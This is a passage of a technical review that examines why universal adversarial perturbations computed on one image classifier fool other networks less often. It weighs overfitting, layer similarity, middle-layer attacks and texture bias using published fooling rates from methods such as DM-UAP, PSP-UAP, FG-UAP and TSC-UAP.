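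In their pathology experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the pattern on a pool of up to seven models, switching between them every eight steps. With more models in the pool, the pattern worked more broadly and evenly on models outside it, but did less damage to each model inside. The models in the pool were still clearly more vulnerable than the others. Overfitting predicts this trade-off, since conflicting gradients from different models stop the pattern from specialising in any one of them.

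Jalwana and colleagues also varied the number of sources and found that more sources generally strengthened the attack, but by very different amounts. When they attacked ImageNet classifiers with their two-class models trained on separate images, the targets' accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 points with one source, 23.0 with two and 33.6 with three. The third source was ResNet-18 and one of the three targets was ResNet-50, so the larger gain from the third source may be due to their related design. Adding ResNet-34 as a fourth source increased the drop by another 20.7 points when the sources had 14 classes, but by only 4.2 when they had the full set. When they attacked two-class models with ImageNet sources instead, the drops were 30.1, 29.3 and 33.8 points for one, two and three sources.

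Even perturbations computed on a diverse group of models can fool unseen models much less often than they fool the source models. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, perturbations tailored to single images and computed on four convolutional networks at once fooled each of those networks at least 99.4% of the time. They fooled four transformers not used in the attack between 32.2% and 67.5% of the time.

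### Varying the noise

Another test of overfitting leaves the source models unchanged. Jalwana and colleagues used a generator that turns random noise into a perturbation. They trained it either on a single fixed noise image or on fresh noise each time, which forced it to produce many different perturbations. Fresh noise increased the average drop in the target models' accuracy from 10.7 to 13.9 points with a large generator, and from 14.3 to 20.5 points with a smaller one. The researchers suggest that a single fixed perturbation overfits the source models.

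These figures are for unseen targets only, so varied noise may have produced stronger perturbations overall. An earlier comparison by Hayes and Danezis makes this less likely. On CIFAR-10, their generators with fixed and varied noise produced error rates of 66.1% and 66.6% on the source model, VGG-19. Together, the studies suggest that varied noise helps on unseen networks without making much difference on the source. But they used different generators, images and classifiers, and neither comparison covers both source and target.

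### CLIP as a single source

One source model can be enough if it is unusual. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses only CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and text to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns both into vectors, with a picture's vector close to that of a fitting caption. The attacker chooses a label, such as "hen", and looks for one pattern that moves the vectors of all images towards that label's vector and away from those of the other labels. This requires the list of possible labels, but not the target's weights or training images.

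On ImageNet classifiers from seven families, the pattern produced the chosen label on 69.7% of images on average. Producing a chosen label is harder than causing any change of label, so the plain fooling rate must have been at least about as high. But the perturbation budget was 32, more than three times the usual 10, and a larger budget generally helps transfer, so the figure can't be compared with the 50.0% that DM-UAP reached from VGG-16 to ResNet-152.

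During training, Xu and colleagues randomly rotated, scaled, shifted and flipped the perturbed images and covered parts of them. In the most relevant test, they left out these changes, and the success rate on ImageNet fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%, depending on the type of target. They describe the changes as a way to stop the pattern from overfitting to a single source, and the size of the fall is consistent with that. However, the comparison covers only the target models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern still worked on CLIP without the random changes, as overfitting would predict, or had become weak everywhere.

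CLIP's broad training isn't enough by itself to make an attack transfer well. Xu and colleagues ran three other attacks with CLIP as the source, and the best averaged 28.2%. Their own attack fell to between 13.6% and 25.0% when it no longer pushed images away from the other labels. A rival method that used several small convolutional networks as sources averaged 52.9%. An attack that uses a single source can therefore transfer better than one that uses a group, if it is designed for that source.

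### How much of the gap is overfitting?

DM-UAP's results on VGG-19 suggest that overfitting to particular weights can explain much of the gap between very similar networks. With SPGD, a pattern trained on VGG-16 had a fooling rate 9.6 points lower on VGG-19 than on VGG-16. With DM-UAP, the gap was 4.3 points. From VGG-19 to VGG-16, the gap fell from 8.6 points with SPGD to 2.3 with DM-UAP. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because the white-box rates had almost no room to rise. Still, varying the weights seems to work well when the target has nearly the same design as the source.

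The remedy is less effective on other designs. From VGG-16 to GoogLeNet, the gap narrowed from 49.4 points with SPGD to 41.2 with DM-UAP. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, it barely changed, from 48.4 points to 48.5. A DM-UAP pattern trained on ResNet-152 changed 92.9% of that model's labels, so ResNet-152 is not much harder to fool than VGG-16. The difference in how easily the two models are fooled can explain at most about 6 of the 48 points.

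Overfitting may still contribute to the remaining gap, because some patterns do work well on both networks. The one DM-UAP computed on ResNet-152 also changed 81.5% of VGG-16's labels. A search on VGG-16 alone doesn't favor such a pattern over one that works only on VGG-16, and small changes to VGG-16's weights don't seem to change that.

The earlier two-dimensional example, in which networks A and B are sensitive along lines 52° apart, shows how overfitting and partly shared boundaries work together. The angle between the lines makes a gap in fooling rates possible, and fitting the pattern to A alone produces it. Such a pattern fools A on 83% of images and B on 51%, while one pointing halfway between the lines would fool both on 75%. But an attacker who has only A doesn't know in which direction B's line lies. With methods such as DM-UAP, the attacker can find out which directions are fragile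 on A, but not which of the robust ones B shares.

One could test this directly by training many copies of VGG-16 from different random starting weights, computing a pattern on one copy and trying it on the rest. If the pattern fooled the other copies less often, the difference would have to come from the weights, since the design and training images would be the same. Computing patterns on more and more copies together would then show how much of the gap in fooling rate between VGG-16 and ResNet-152 remains when a pattern can't depend on the quirks of any one copy.

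## Third explanation: networks that agree early and diverge in depth

Classifiers trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar filters in their first layers, mostly for edges and patches of colour. Their later layers can differ more. A perturbation that relies on the source model's late features may therefore have little effect on a network with different late features, while one that disturbs the early layers should still affect it. If so, attackers could narrow the transfer gap by targeting early layers.

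### Similarity from layer to layer

Before designing their generator, Hashemi and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images to measure how quickly networks diverge with depth. For each of the first six layers, they averaged the maps from all the filters into a single picture, then compared VGG-16's picture with the one from the same-numbered layer of another network.

Their measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is usually used to judge how alike two versions of a photograph look. For a small window a in one picture and the matching window b in the other, it is

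SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean value, σ² is its variance and σₐ_b is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures with unrelated patterns score close to 0.

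| Similarity to VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Layer 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Layer 3 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Layer 4 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Layer 5 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Layer 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

VGG-19 stays fairly similar to VGG-16 through all six layers, while both ResNets have almost nothing in common with VGG-16 by layer 5. This fits the high transfer rates between the two VGGs.

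However, SSIM can be low for reasons largely unrelated to what a network detects. Doubling every value in a map gives a score of only about 0.64 against the original, even though the next layer's weights could easily undo the doubling. Differences in resolution can also lower the score. A ResNet's first layer halves the image's width and height, and a pooling step halves them again before the second layer, while VGG-16 keeps the full resolution for two layers. Averaging the maps also hides which filters responded, so two layers could detect the same features and still produce different averages.

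The same layer number also corresponds to different relative depths in different networks. Layer 6 is more than a third of the way through VGG-16 but only about 4% of the way through ResNet-152. This difference can't be the whole reason for the low scores, because layer 6 is a third of the way through ResNet-18, which scores just as low.

### Adding the first layer to the loss

Hashemi and colleagues concluded that a perturbation should transfer better if it strongly disturbs the first layer. They trained their generator to

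maximise α · loss(x + v) + (1 − α) · log ‖A₁(x + v)‖₂, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. In the second term, A₁ is the average of the first layer's maps, so the term grows when the perturbed image produces stronger responses there. The weight α was 0.7.

They compared the result with GAP (generative adversarial perturbations), the earlier generator method on which they had built theirs:

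| Source and target | GAP | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-19 | 70.4% | 82.4% |

All four transfer rates rose, but the white-box rates did too. On VGG-16, the white-box rate rose from GAP's 83.7% to 95.7%. That 12-point increase is larger than either transfer gain from VGG-16, so the gap between white-box and transfer rates widened. For ResNet-152, whether the gap widened or narrowed depends on which figure for GAP is right. Hashemi and colleagues give GAP's white-box rate there as 82.7%, which would mean the gap narrowed. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) lists 82.7% as GAP's rate on GoogLeNet and 59.2% as its rate on ResNet-152, which would mean the gap widened.

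Layer similarity also can't explain why transfer between VGG-16 and ResNet-152 is 86.2% in one direction and 36.3% in the other, because SSIM is the same whichever network comes first. It also doesn't explain why VGG-16's pattern changed 50.0% of ResNet-18's labels but only 36.3% of ResNet-152's, since the two ResNets are about equally dissimilar to VGG-16.

The natural test of the first-layer term is to remove it and see whether transfer gets worse. Hashemi and colleagues did vary α, but they measured only white-box rates:

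| Weight α | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first layer only) | 8.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 95.2% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| 1 (cross-entropy only) | 92.9% | 71.9% | 88.9% | 85.3% | 84.7% |

These figures therefore don't test the claim about transfer. They are also uneven evidence for a stronger attack, because most of the improvement from α = 1 to α = 0.7 comes from VGG-19. On the other three networks, the first-layer term added an average of 1.4 points.

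In the row for α = 0, the pattern was trained only to strengthen the first layer's average response, and it fooled the networks no more often than random noise, which changed 8% to 9% of labels on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Stronger responses in the first layer are not enough to change the label. The pattern also has to affect the later layers in a way that changes it, and the cross-entropy term trains the pattern to do that using only the source model.

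### Perturbations made without images

The first-layer term came from a line of work on data-free perturbations, which attackers compute from the source model without any photographs. Without photographs there are no labels to change, so these methods try to overload the network's features instead. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, fed the pattern v to the network on its own and looked for the v that would

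maximise Σᵢ log āᵢ(v), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

where āᵢ is the mean activation of convolutional layer i. An activation is a filter's output after a step called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product of all the means, so one layer with a very weak response pulls the whole objective down. The search therefore has to raise the activations in every layer. The idea is that false responses in one layer mislead the next, until the network can no longer recognise the photograph underneath.

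Across five networks, the white-box rates averaged 61.9% and the transfer rates 41.3%. The patterns were weak but took only one or two minutes to compute, compared with about an hour or more for the 2017 algorithm on the same three networks. Mopuri and Garg also tested the patterns on copies of the networks trained on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points on VGG-16 and 6.1 points on GoogLeNet, compared with 18.9 and 24.5 points for the 2017 algorithm. Patterns computed without photographs seem to be less tied to the source's training data, although the fooling rates of weak patterns also have less room to fall.

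GD-UAP, the 2018 successor, replaced the mean activation with the Euclidean norm of a layer's activations, ‖Aᵢ(v)‖₂, which gives more weight to strong responses. During training the network received only values between −10 and 10, but real photographs have values up to 255, which can mask the perturbation. GD-UAP therefore added random noise with about the same mean and range as photographs. This raised the white-box fooling rate on VGG-16 from 45.5% to 63.1%, and using real photographs raised it to 77.8%.

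In the GD-UAP experiments on VGG-16, the change relative to the normal activations grew steadily from layer to layer. This makes it hard to separate the effects of early layers from those of late ones. A small disturbance in a shared early layer can become large in the source network because of how its later layers process it, and another network's later layers may not amplify it in the same way.

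### TRM-UAP and the choice of layers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, argued that earlier data-free patterns transferred poorly because they disturbed all layers equally. Their method ignores the deepest layers. It also uses the filter outputs before ReLU, split into a positive part C⁺ and a negative part C⁻, to

maximise Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁺(x + v)‖₂ − β · Σ log ‖Cᵢ⁻(x + v)‖₂

The first sum runs over the first l′ convolutional layers and the second over the first l″. The images x are made artificially from random noise and jigsaw-like patterns that become more complex as training goes on. Shrinking the negative outputs moves some of them from just below zero to just above it. These then pass through ReLU, and the first sum can increase them further.

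The positive and negative terms together beat the positive term alone by about 8 to 18 points, both on the source network and on others. This is evidence about how the negative term affects transfer, not which layers to keep. To choose how many layers to keep, Liu, Feng and colleagues tried many combinations but reported only white-box rates. They concluded that shallow layers are better for transfer, but their experiment, like Hashemi and colleagues' test of α, did not test transfer.

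In another experiment, they compared a pattern from the first 80% of VGG-16's layers with one from the last 20%. They checked which labels VGG-16 gave the patterns and the perturbed images, but again did not measure fooling rates on other networks. The first 80% is also a broad definition of "shallow", since it includes about ten of the network's 13 convolutional layers.

### PSP-UAP: using the pattern as its own training data

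Lee and colleagues saw a different problem with data-free methods. Noise and jigsaw patterns contain none of the varied content of photographs, so a pattern trained on them may learn to disturb only a narrow set of features. But a partly trained UAP already contains shapes and textures to which the network responds strongly, and the network often gives different labels to different parts of it. Lee and colleagues' method, PSP-UAP ("pseudo-semantic prior"), therefore cuts up the pattern and uses the pieces as substitute photographs. Each training step works as follows:

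1. Add random noise to the current pattern v.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to full size.
3. Add v to each piece, then apply a rotation, a change of scale or a shuffling of blocks, chosen at random.
4. Give more weight to pieces whose predicted probabilities v has changed least.
5. Move v so as to raise the activations in the chosen convolutional layers, and clip it to the budget.

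The method needs no photographs for training, and the substitute images change as the pattern develops. Early in training the patterns are especially varied. Random changes to the images made results worse when the inputs were only noise, but improved transfer when the inputs were pieces of the pattern. Lee and colleagues explain this by the pieces' richer content. (The published formula puts the weights from step 4 inside a logarithm, where a fixed weight would have no effect on the gradient, so the code presumably applies them differently.)

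The two methods also use different shares of each network's convolutional layers, counted from the input:

| Source | TRM-UAP, positive term | TRM-UAP, negative term | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% | 65% |
| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% | 55% |

PSP-UAP transfers better than TRM-UAP, even though it uses every convolutional layer of the VGGs and far more of ResNet-152 than TRM-UAP does. If early layers were the key to transfer, using these extra layers should have been a disadvantage. The PSP-UAP pattern from VGG-16 changed 74.1% of ResNet-152's labels, compared with 61.4% for TRM-UAP. Averaged over all 20 transfers between the five networks, the rates were 70.4% and 60.0%. Patterns can therefore transfer well even when deeper layers are used to make them. The comparison doesn't show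 that deeper layers help, because PSP-UAP also changed the training inputs.

### Less effective on the source, more effective elsewhere

Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with SGA, the gradient-aggregation method, which trains on real photographs and attacks the source model's output. With ResNet-152 as the source, the fooling rates were:

| Target | SGA | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (white-box) | 94.0% | 85.7% |
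| VGG-16 | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-19 | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 58.8% |

PSP-UAP did 8 points worse on its source network, ResNet-152, but better on every other network. Its pattern even fooled both VGGs more often than it fooled ResNet-152. A general difference in strength can't explain these results.

Averaged over all five sources, SGA had a white-box rate of 95.9% and a transfer rate of 63.9%, a gap of 32.0 points. For PSP-UAP the figures were 90.0% and 70.4%, a gap of 19.5 points. About half of the difference between the two gaps comes from PSP-UAP's better transfer and half from its lower white-box rate. However, SGA transferred slightly better from GoogLeNet (71.8% against 70.1% on average) and better between the two VGGs.

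The SGA rates are the ones its inventors published, so the two methods may have been tested on different copies of the networks. But this difference is unlikely to explain the largest gains. For perturbations made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-152, PSP-UAP reached 74.1% and SGA 49.0%. When Zhang and colleagues reran SGA for their own comparison, they got 48.3% for the same pair.

The result fits the overfitting explanation, because PSP-UAP isn't directly optimized to change the source's prediction and is therefore less likely than SGA to rely on details unique to that network. It still depends partly on the source's prediction, because step 4 uses the model's predicted probabilities to weight the pieces. The random changes to the images probably contribute too, since Lee and colleagues found that they improved transfer but sometimes lowered the white-box rate.

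### The case for the middle layers

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Nakka and Salzmann argued that the best features to attack are in a network's middle layers. They looked at the kinds of image that most strongly activate individual filters in several networks. The first layers responded to colours and edges and the last ones to whole objects, in ways that differed between networks. Filters in the middle layers responded to textures that looked similar across networks.

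They trained a generator to maximise the squared distance between the clean and perturbed images' features in a single middle layer. For VGG-16 they used the eighth of its 13 convolutional layers, which is deeper than any layer Hashemi and colleagues compared. In that comparison, the VGG-16 and ResNet maps had already stopped looking alike by layer 5. The findings are compatible if networks contain similar filters whose average responses differ, which SSIM can't detect.

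The generator makes a new perturbation for each image, so these are not universal perturbations. Nakka and Salzmann compared it with GAP and with CDA, another generator method, both of which attack the network's output. All three used a budget of 10. The averages below are for five source models, tested on 5,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | White-box rate | Transfer rate | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
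| GAP | 98.7% | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| CDA | 99.5% | 76.5% | 53.6% |
| Middle-layer features | 99.6% | 86.8% | 68.4% |

The white-box rates are nearly identical, so the improvement in transfer can't simply reflect a higher fooling rate on the source. This result is better evidence that the choice of features matters than Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with GAP, where both rates rose.

Another experiment used a source network trained on chest X-rays, which shared no training images or labels with the ImageNet classifiers. The middle-layer attack still changed an average of 68.5% of the classifiers' labels. GAP and CDA, which attack the output, changed 59.0% and 50.0%, so they also transferred to some extent, but attacking the shared features worked better.

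Attacking early layers worked poorly. Nakka and Salzmann found that it needed a larger budget, which fits the near-zero effect of the first-layer term on its own. Attacking the top layers worked well on the source but transferred badly. Nakka and Salzmann found the best layer in each source by testing about five blocks, and that choice held for every target they tried.

Later work on perturbations for single images mostly shares this view. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* says that attacks on intermediate layers transfer well. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) goes further, claiming that different networks often extract very similar high-level features for the same task. It combines an attack on deep features with one on the output, because deep-feature attacks transfer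 better but don't aim directly at a wrong result.

These results may not carry over fully to universal perturbations. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) computed universal and per-image perturbations of the same size on a ResNet-18 and tested both on VGG-16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. The universal perturbations transferred much less effectively to both networks. The features that universal perturbations exploit can therefore differ even between networks with the same design, like the two ResNet-18s.

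### Early layers or less fitting to the outputs?

FG-UAP is a useful check because it attacks the end of the network rather than the first layer. Ye and colleagues used the features just before the final layer, which computes the scores for the labels, and trained the pattern to make the features of clean and perturbed images point in directions as different as possible. They chose these features because, late in training, they become nearly identical for images from the same class, which should make it easier for one pattern to affect all of those images.

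If late features were too specific to transfer, FG-UAP should have done badly on other networks. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16 it reached 86.1%, almost the same as the 86.2% of Hashemi and colleagues with their first-layer term. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152 it reached 45.8%, about 9 points more than theirs. VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 appear in the experiments on all five methods below, so the averages cover three white-box rates and six transfer rates each:

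| Method | What the pattern attacks | White-box rate | Transfer rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Output and first layer | 93.4% | 68.8% | 24.6 |
| SGA | Output | 96.7% | 75.1% | 21.6 |
| FG-UAP | Features before the final layer | 97.2% | 75.5% | 21.7 |
| TRM-UAP | Early and middle layers | 84.4% | 73.1% | 11.3 |
| PSP-UAP | Most or all convolutional layers | 92.2% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

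The method with an explicit first-layer term has the lowest transfer rate and the largest gap. TRM-UAP, which leaves out the deepest layers, has a small gap mainly because its white-box rate is low, and it transfers slightly less well than SGA or FG-UAP. Small differences in the table mean little, because these methods differ in much more than their choice of layers and the copies of the networks may differ too. But the table gives no evidence that early layers are especially good for transfer.

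The best evidence for early layers comes from the singular-vector patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which worked best when computed from layers near the input. These patterns kept most of their effect on other networks, though they were much weaker. The GD-UAP experiments include an indirect test on a hybrid network whose first layers are fixed mathematical filters instead of learned ones. Patterns computed on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid about 13 percentage points less often than they fooled each other's source network, but still on 25% to 39% of images. The drop could mean that learned early filters help patterns transfer, but the fixed filters are designed to be stable under small changes to the image, so the hybrid may simply be harder to fool.

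The better explanation of the gains is that these attacks fit the source's outputs less closely. This explains why PSP-UAP has a lower white-box rate but higher transfer rates, and why middle-layer attacks transferred better than GAP and CDA when all three were almost perfect on the source. FG-UAP limits this explanation, because it doesn't use the label scores at all but transfers no better than SGA. Its features are only one layer away from the scores, so it can probably exploit nearly all the same peculiarities of the source. An attack seems to become less dependent on the source only if it targets earlier layers or many layers at once.

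The early-layer idea could still be partly right, since the experiments that would settle it are incomplete. Hashemi and colleagues computed patterns with and without the first-layer term, and Liu, Feng and colleagues computed them with different numbers of layers. Testing those patterns on unseen networks would show whether the choice of layers improves transfer when everything else stays the same.

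## Fourth explanation: textures and dominant labels

A universal perturbation often looks like a repeated texture when its contrast is turned up. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes one from ResNet-50 that resembles coral. The network labels the pattern "coral" on its own, and gives the same label to many photographs with the pattern added. On this view, a UAP consists of features that the source network strongly associates with a few labels. A network that has learned other textures, or responds to the same ones only at another size, should therefore be harder to fool.

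### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an early sign of this in the labels that GoogLeNet gave to perturbed images. They drew a graph with a point for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if the pattern moved most images of class i to j. The graph fell into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to the same label, which they called a dominant label. The algorithm isn't designed to produce any particular label, so they suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and are therefore easy to reach from most photographs.

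Some of this structure follows from how the graph is defined. Only one label can receive more than half of a class's images, so each point has at most one outgoing arrow. In any such graph, all the arrows in a connected group lead eventually to one end point or one loop. The more informative finding is that so many arrows go straight to the same few labels.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) drew a similar graph for VOC2012, which has only 20 kinds of object. The graph again showed dominant labels, but it also showed strong links between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog. The fooling rate therefore probably includes some switches to similar labels as well as switches to dominant ones.

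The size of the regions can't be the only thing that matters, because an attacker can make almost any label dominant. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) computed a targeted pattern for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, meaning one that pushes all images towards that label, on three versions of ResNet-50. The patterns produced the chosen label on roughly 30% to 80% of images, and most patterns did so on 50% to 70%. An ordinary search may end at the labels whose features are easiest to build within the budget.

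One pattern can also contain features of several labels. When Lee and colleagues gave DenseNet-121 a partly trained PSP-UAP pattern, the network labelled the whole pattern "safe" but labelled crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". PSP-UAP enlarges its crops, so the labels may differ because of the texture's larger scale as well as the crops' content.

### Photograph or pattern?

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured how much the photograph and the pattern each contribute to the output. They worked with the logits, which are the network's scores for all the labels before softmax. They ran the network on the photograph a, on the pattern b and on their sum c, and then calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists of scores:

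r(a, c) = cov(Lₐ, L_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here Lₐ and L_c are the scores for a and c, cov is their covariance, and σ is the standard deviation of each list. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. An invented network with four labels shows how it works:

| Label | Photograph alone | Pattern alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
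| Dog | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coral | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The scores for the sum of the photograph and the pattern correlate weakly with those for the photograph (0.19) and strongly with those for the pattern (0.98), so the pattern dominates and the label changes from dog to coral.

To check the measure, Zhang, Benz and colleagues added the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In one pair the correlations were 0.88 and 0.19, and VGG-19 gave the sum the label of the first photograph, "wood rabbit". In 445 of the pairs, the sum had the same label as one of its two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555, the sum had a new label, and the two correlations were closer together. The measure is therefore good at identifying which input dominates, if either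 does.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples*, give results for individual photographs with untargeted UAPs, the ordinary kind:

| Photograph and network | Correlation with photograph | Correlation with pattern | New label and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorikeet, VGG-19 | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier, 6% |
| Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | −0.04 | 0.76 | Chow, 16% |
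| Water tower, AlexNet | 0.25 | 0.62 | Bib, 7% |
| Pineapple, VGG-19 | 0.96 | −0.11 | Pineapple, almost 100% |

In the first three cases the pattern dominated the output, although the photograph is much more visible to a person. By contrast, a perturbation tailored to the lorikeet photograph changed the label to "macaw" even though the correlation was 0.95 with the photograph and −0.01 with the perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations are features in their own right and that photographs act like noise on top of them. The pineapple photograph kept its label because its features were unusually strong, and it also dominated a photograph of a jeep when they added the two together.

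The new labels in the first three rows have low probabilities, so these patterns overrode the photograph without giving strong evidence for any one label. But a targeted pattern aimed at "sea lion" gave both the lorikeet and the shuttle that label with a probability of nearly 100%. The description of a UAP as strong evidence for a few labels therefore fits targeted patterns better than the ordinary ones in the cross-model matrices.

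If photographs are only noise to the pattern, it should matter little which ones the attacker uses. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this with patterns aimed at eight labels on five networks. Patterns computed from ImageNet photographs produced the chosen label on an average of 64.3% of images, compared with 60.6% for patterns computed from Places365, a collection of scenes. Some real background is necessary, however. When they used plain white images, VGG-19 labelled the finished pattern "sea lion", but the pattern produced that label on only 0.1% of photographs. When they used random noise, the network labelled the pattern "zebra", which they attributed to its stripes. A pattern can therefore contain a label's features and still fail if the network doesn't recognise those features once the pattern is added to a photograph.

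### Texture bias and the cue-conflict test

There is independent evidence that texture strongly affects these networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture point to different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. Networks and people then sorted the images into 16 categories. In this "cue-conflict test", texture bias is the share of texture answers among all the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

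| | Texture answers | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| People | 4.1% | 95.9% |

Networks can classify many ImageNet images from local detail alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

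They also built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet where each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps to predict the label. ResNet-50 gave the shape answer 81% of the time after training on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet. The two trained networks have the same design but respond very differently to texture, so they are useful for testing this explanation of the transfer gap.

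### How texture could produce a transfer gap

For a photograph x, m(x) is the network's score for the photograph's label minus its highest score for any other label, and s is the amount by which the pattern shifts the scores towards another label. The label changes when s is greater than m(x). The attacker chooses a texture that makes s large on the source network. If the same texture produces a smaller s on the target, fewer labels change there.

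The shift could be smaller on the target because the target never learned to associate that texture with any label, or because its filters respond to the texture at a different size. The target has to respond more weakly for the transfer rate to fall. If the source associates a pattern with coral and the target associates it just as strongly with a puck, most labels will change on both models.

This account is compatible with partly shared decision boundaries, but it adds a claim about which directions the networks share. It makes two testable predictions. Transfer should fall when two networks have the same design but use texture differently, and it should change when the attacker changes the scale of the texture.

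### Rescaling the texture

Huang and colleagues noticed that the coral texture in their ResNet-50 pattern was clear in the corners but weak in the centre. They had computed the pattern with the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues, and it changed 80.3% of labels. Pasting the top left quarter over the centre raised the rate to 81.1%. Filling the centre with four copies of a smaller piece raised it to 84.3%, without further training.

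Their method, texture scale-constrained UAP (TSC-UAP), builds this repetition into the search. Instead of optimising a full pattern, it optimises one small tile and repeats it α times across and α times down:

maximise over t: (1/N) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ + tile(t, α)), subject to ‖t‖∞ ≤ ξ

With α = 8, the tile is 28 pixels wide. At each step the algorithm fills the image with copies of the tile, calculates the gradient with respect to the tile alone and clips the tile to the budget. Huang and colleagues tested six values of α on ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices. They used 1,000 training images and a budget of 10. The averages from their results are:

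| α | Tile width, in pixels | White-box rate | Transfer rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 80.7% | 40.4% | 40.3 |
| 2 | 112 | 88.4% | 48.7% | 39.6 |
| 4 | 56 | 90.6% | 53.7% | 36.9 |
| 8 | 28 | 90.9% | 55.6% | 35.3 |
| 16 | 14 | 84.7% | 50.3% | 34.4 |
| 32 | 7 | 64.8% | 51.6% | 13.2 |

As α increased from 1 to 8, the white-box rate rose by 10.2 points and the transfer rate by 15.2, so the gap narrowed by 5 points. Huang and colleagues report a larger average gain in transfer, 21.44 points, but they chose the best tile size for each pair of networks after testing on the target. An attacker who can't test on the target would have to choose one size beforehand.

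Repetition matters as well as the texture itself, because the texture has to cover most of the image. Keeping only one of the four copies in the α = 2 pattern for ResNet-50 reduced the fooling rate from 87.2% to between 18.5% and 23.3%, depending on the corner kept.

These results show that scale matters, but not that the networks respond to the same texture at different scales. Tiling also reduces the number of values to search from 150,528 for a full pattern to 2,352 for a 28-pixel tile, which leaves less room to fit the peculiarities of the source network or the training images. With only ten training images, tiling raised the white-box rate on ResNet-50 from 22.0% to 71.7%, which suggests that it reduces overfitting to the images. It could reduce overfitting to the source network in the same way.

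The transfer of the smallest tiles is the hardest to explain by recognisable textures. Huang and colleagues say that people usually can't make out a category's texture when α is above 8, yet the transfer rate at α = 32 was 11 points higher than without tiling. Patterns from MobileNet-v2 transferred best at that size, averaging 49.6%, compared with 29.5% for full-size patterns.

Their targeted patterns give a similar result. For five chosen labels on ResNet-50, patterns with α = 2 changed the network's label on 66.5% of images on average and produced the chosen label on 35.9%. With α = 32, they still changed the label on 41.4% of images but produced the chosen one on only 0.1%. So a fine repeated pattern can fool a network without containing the features of the intended label. It may disrupt the features of the photograph, or it may contain features of some other label.

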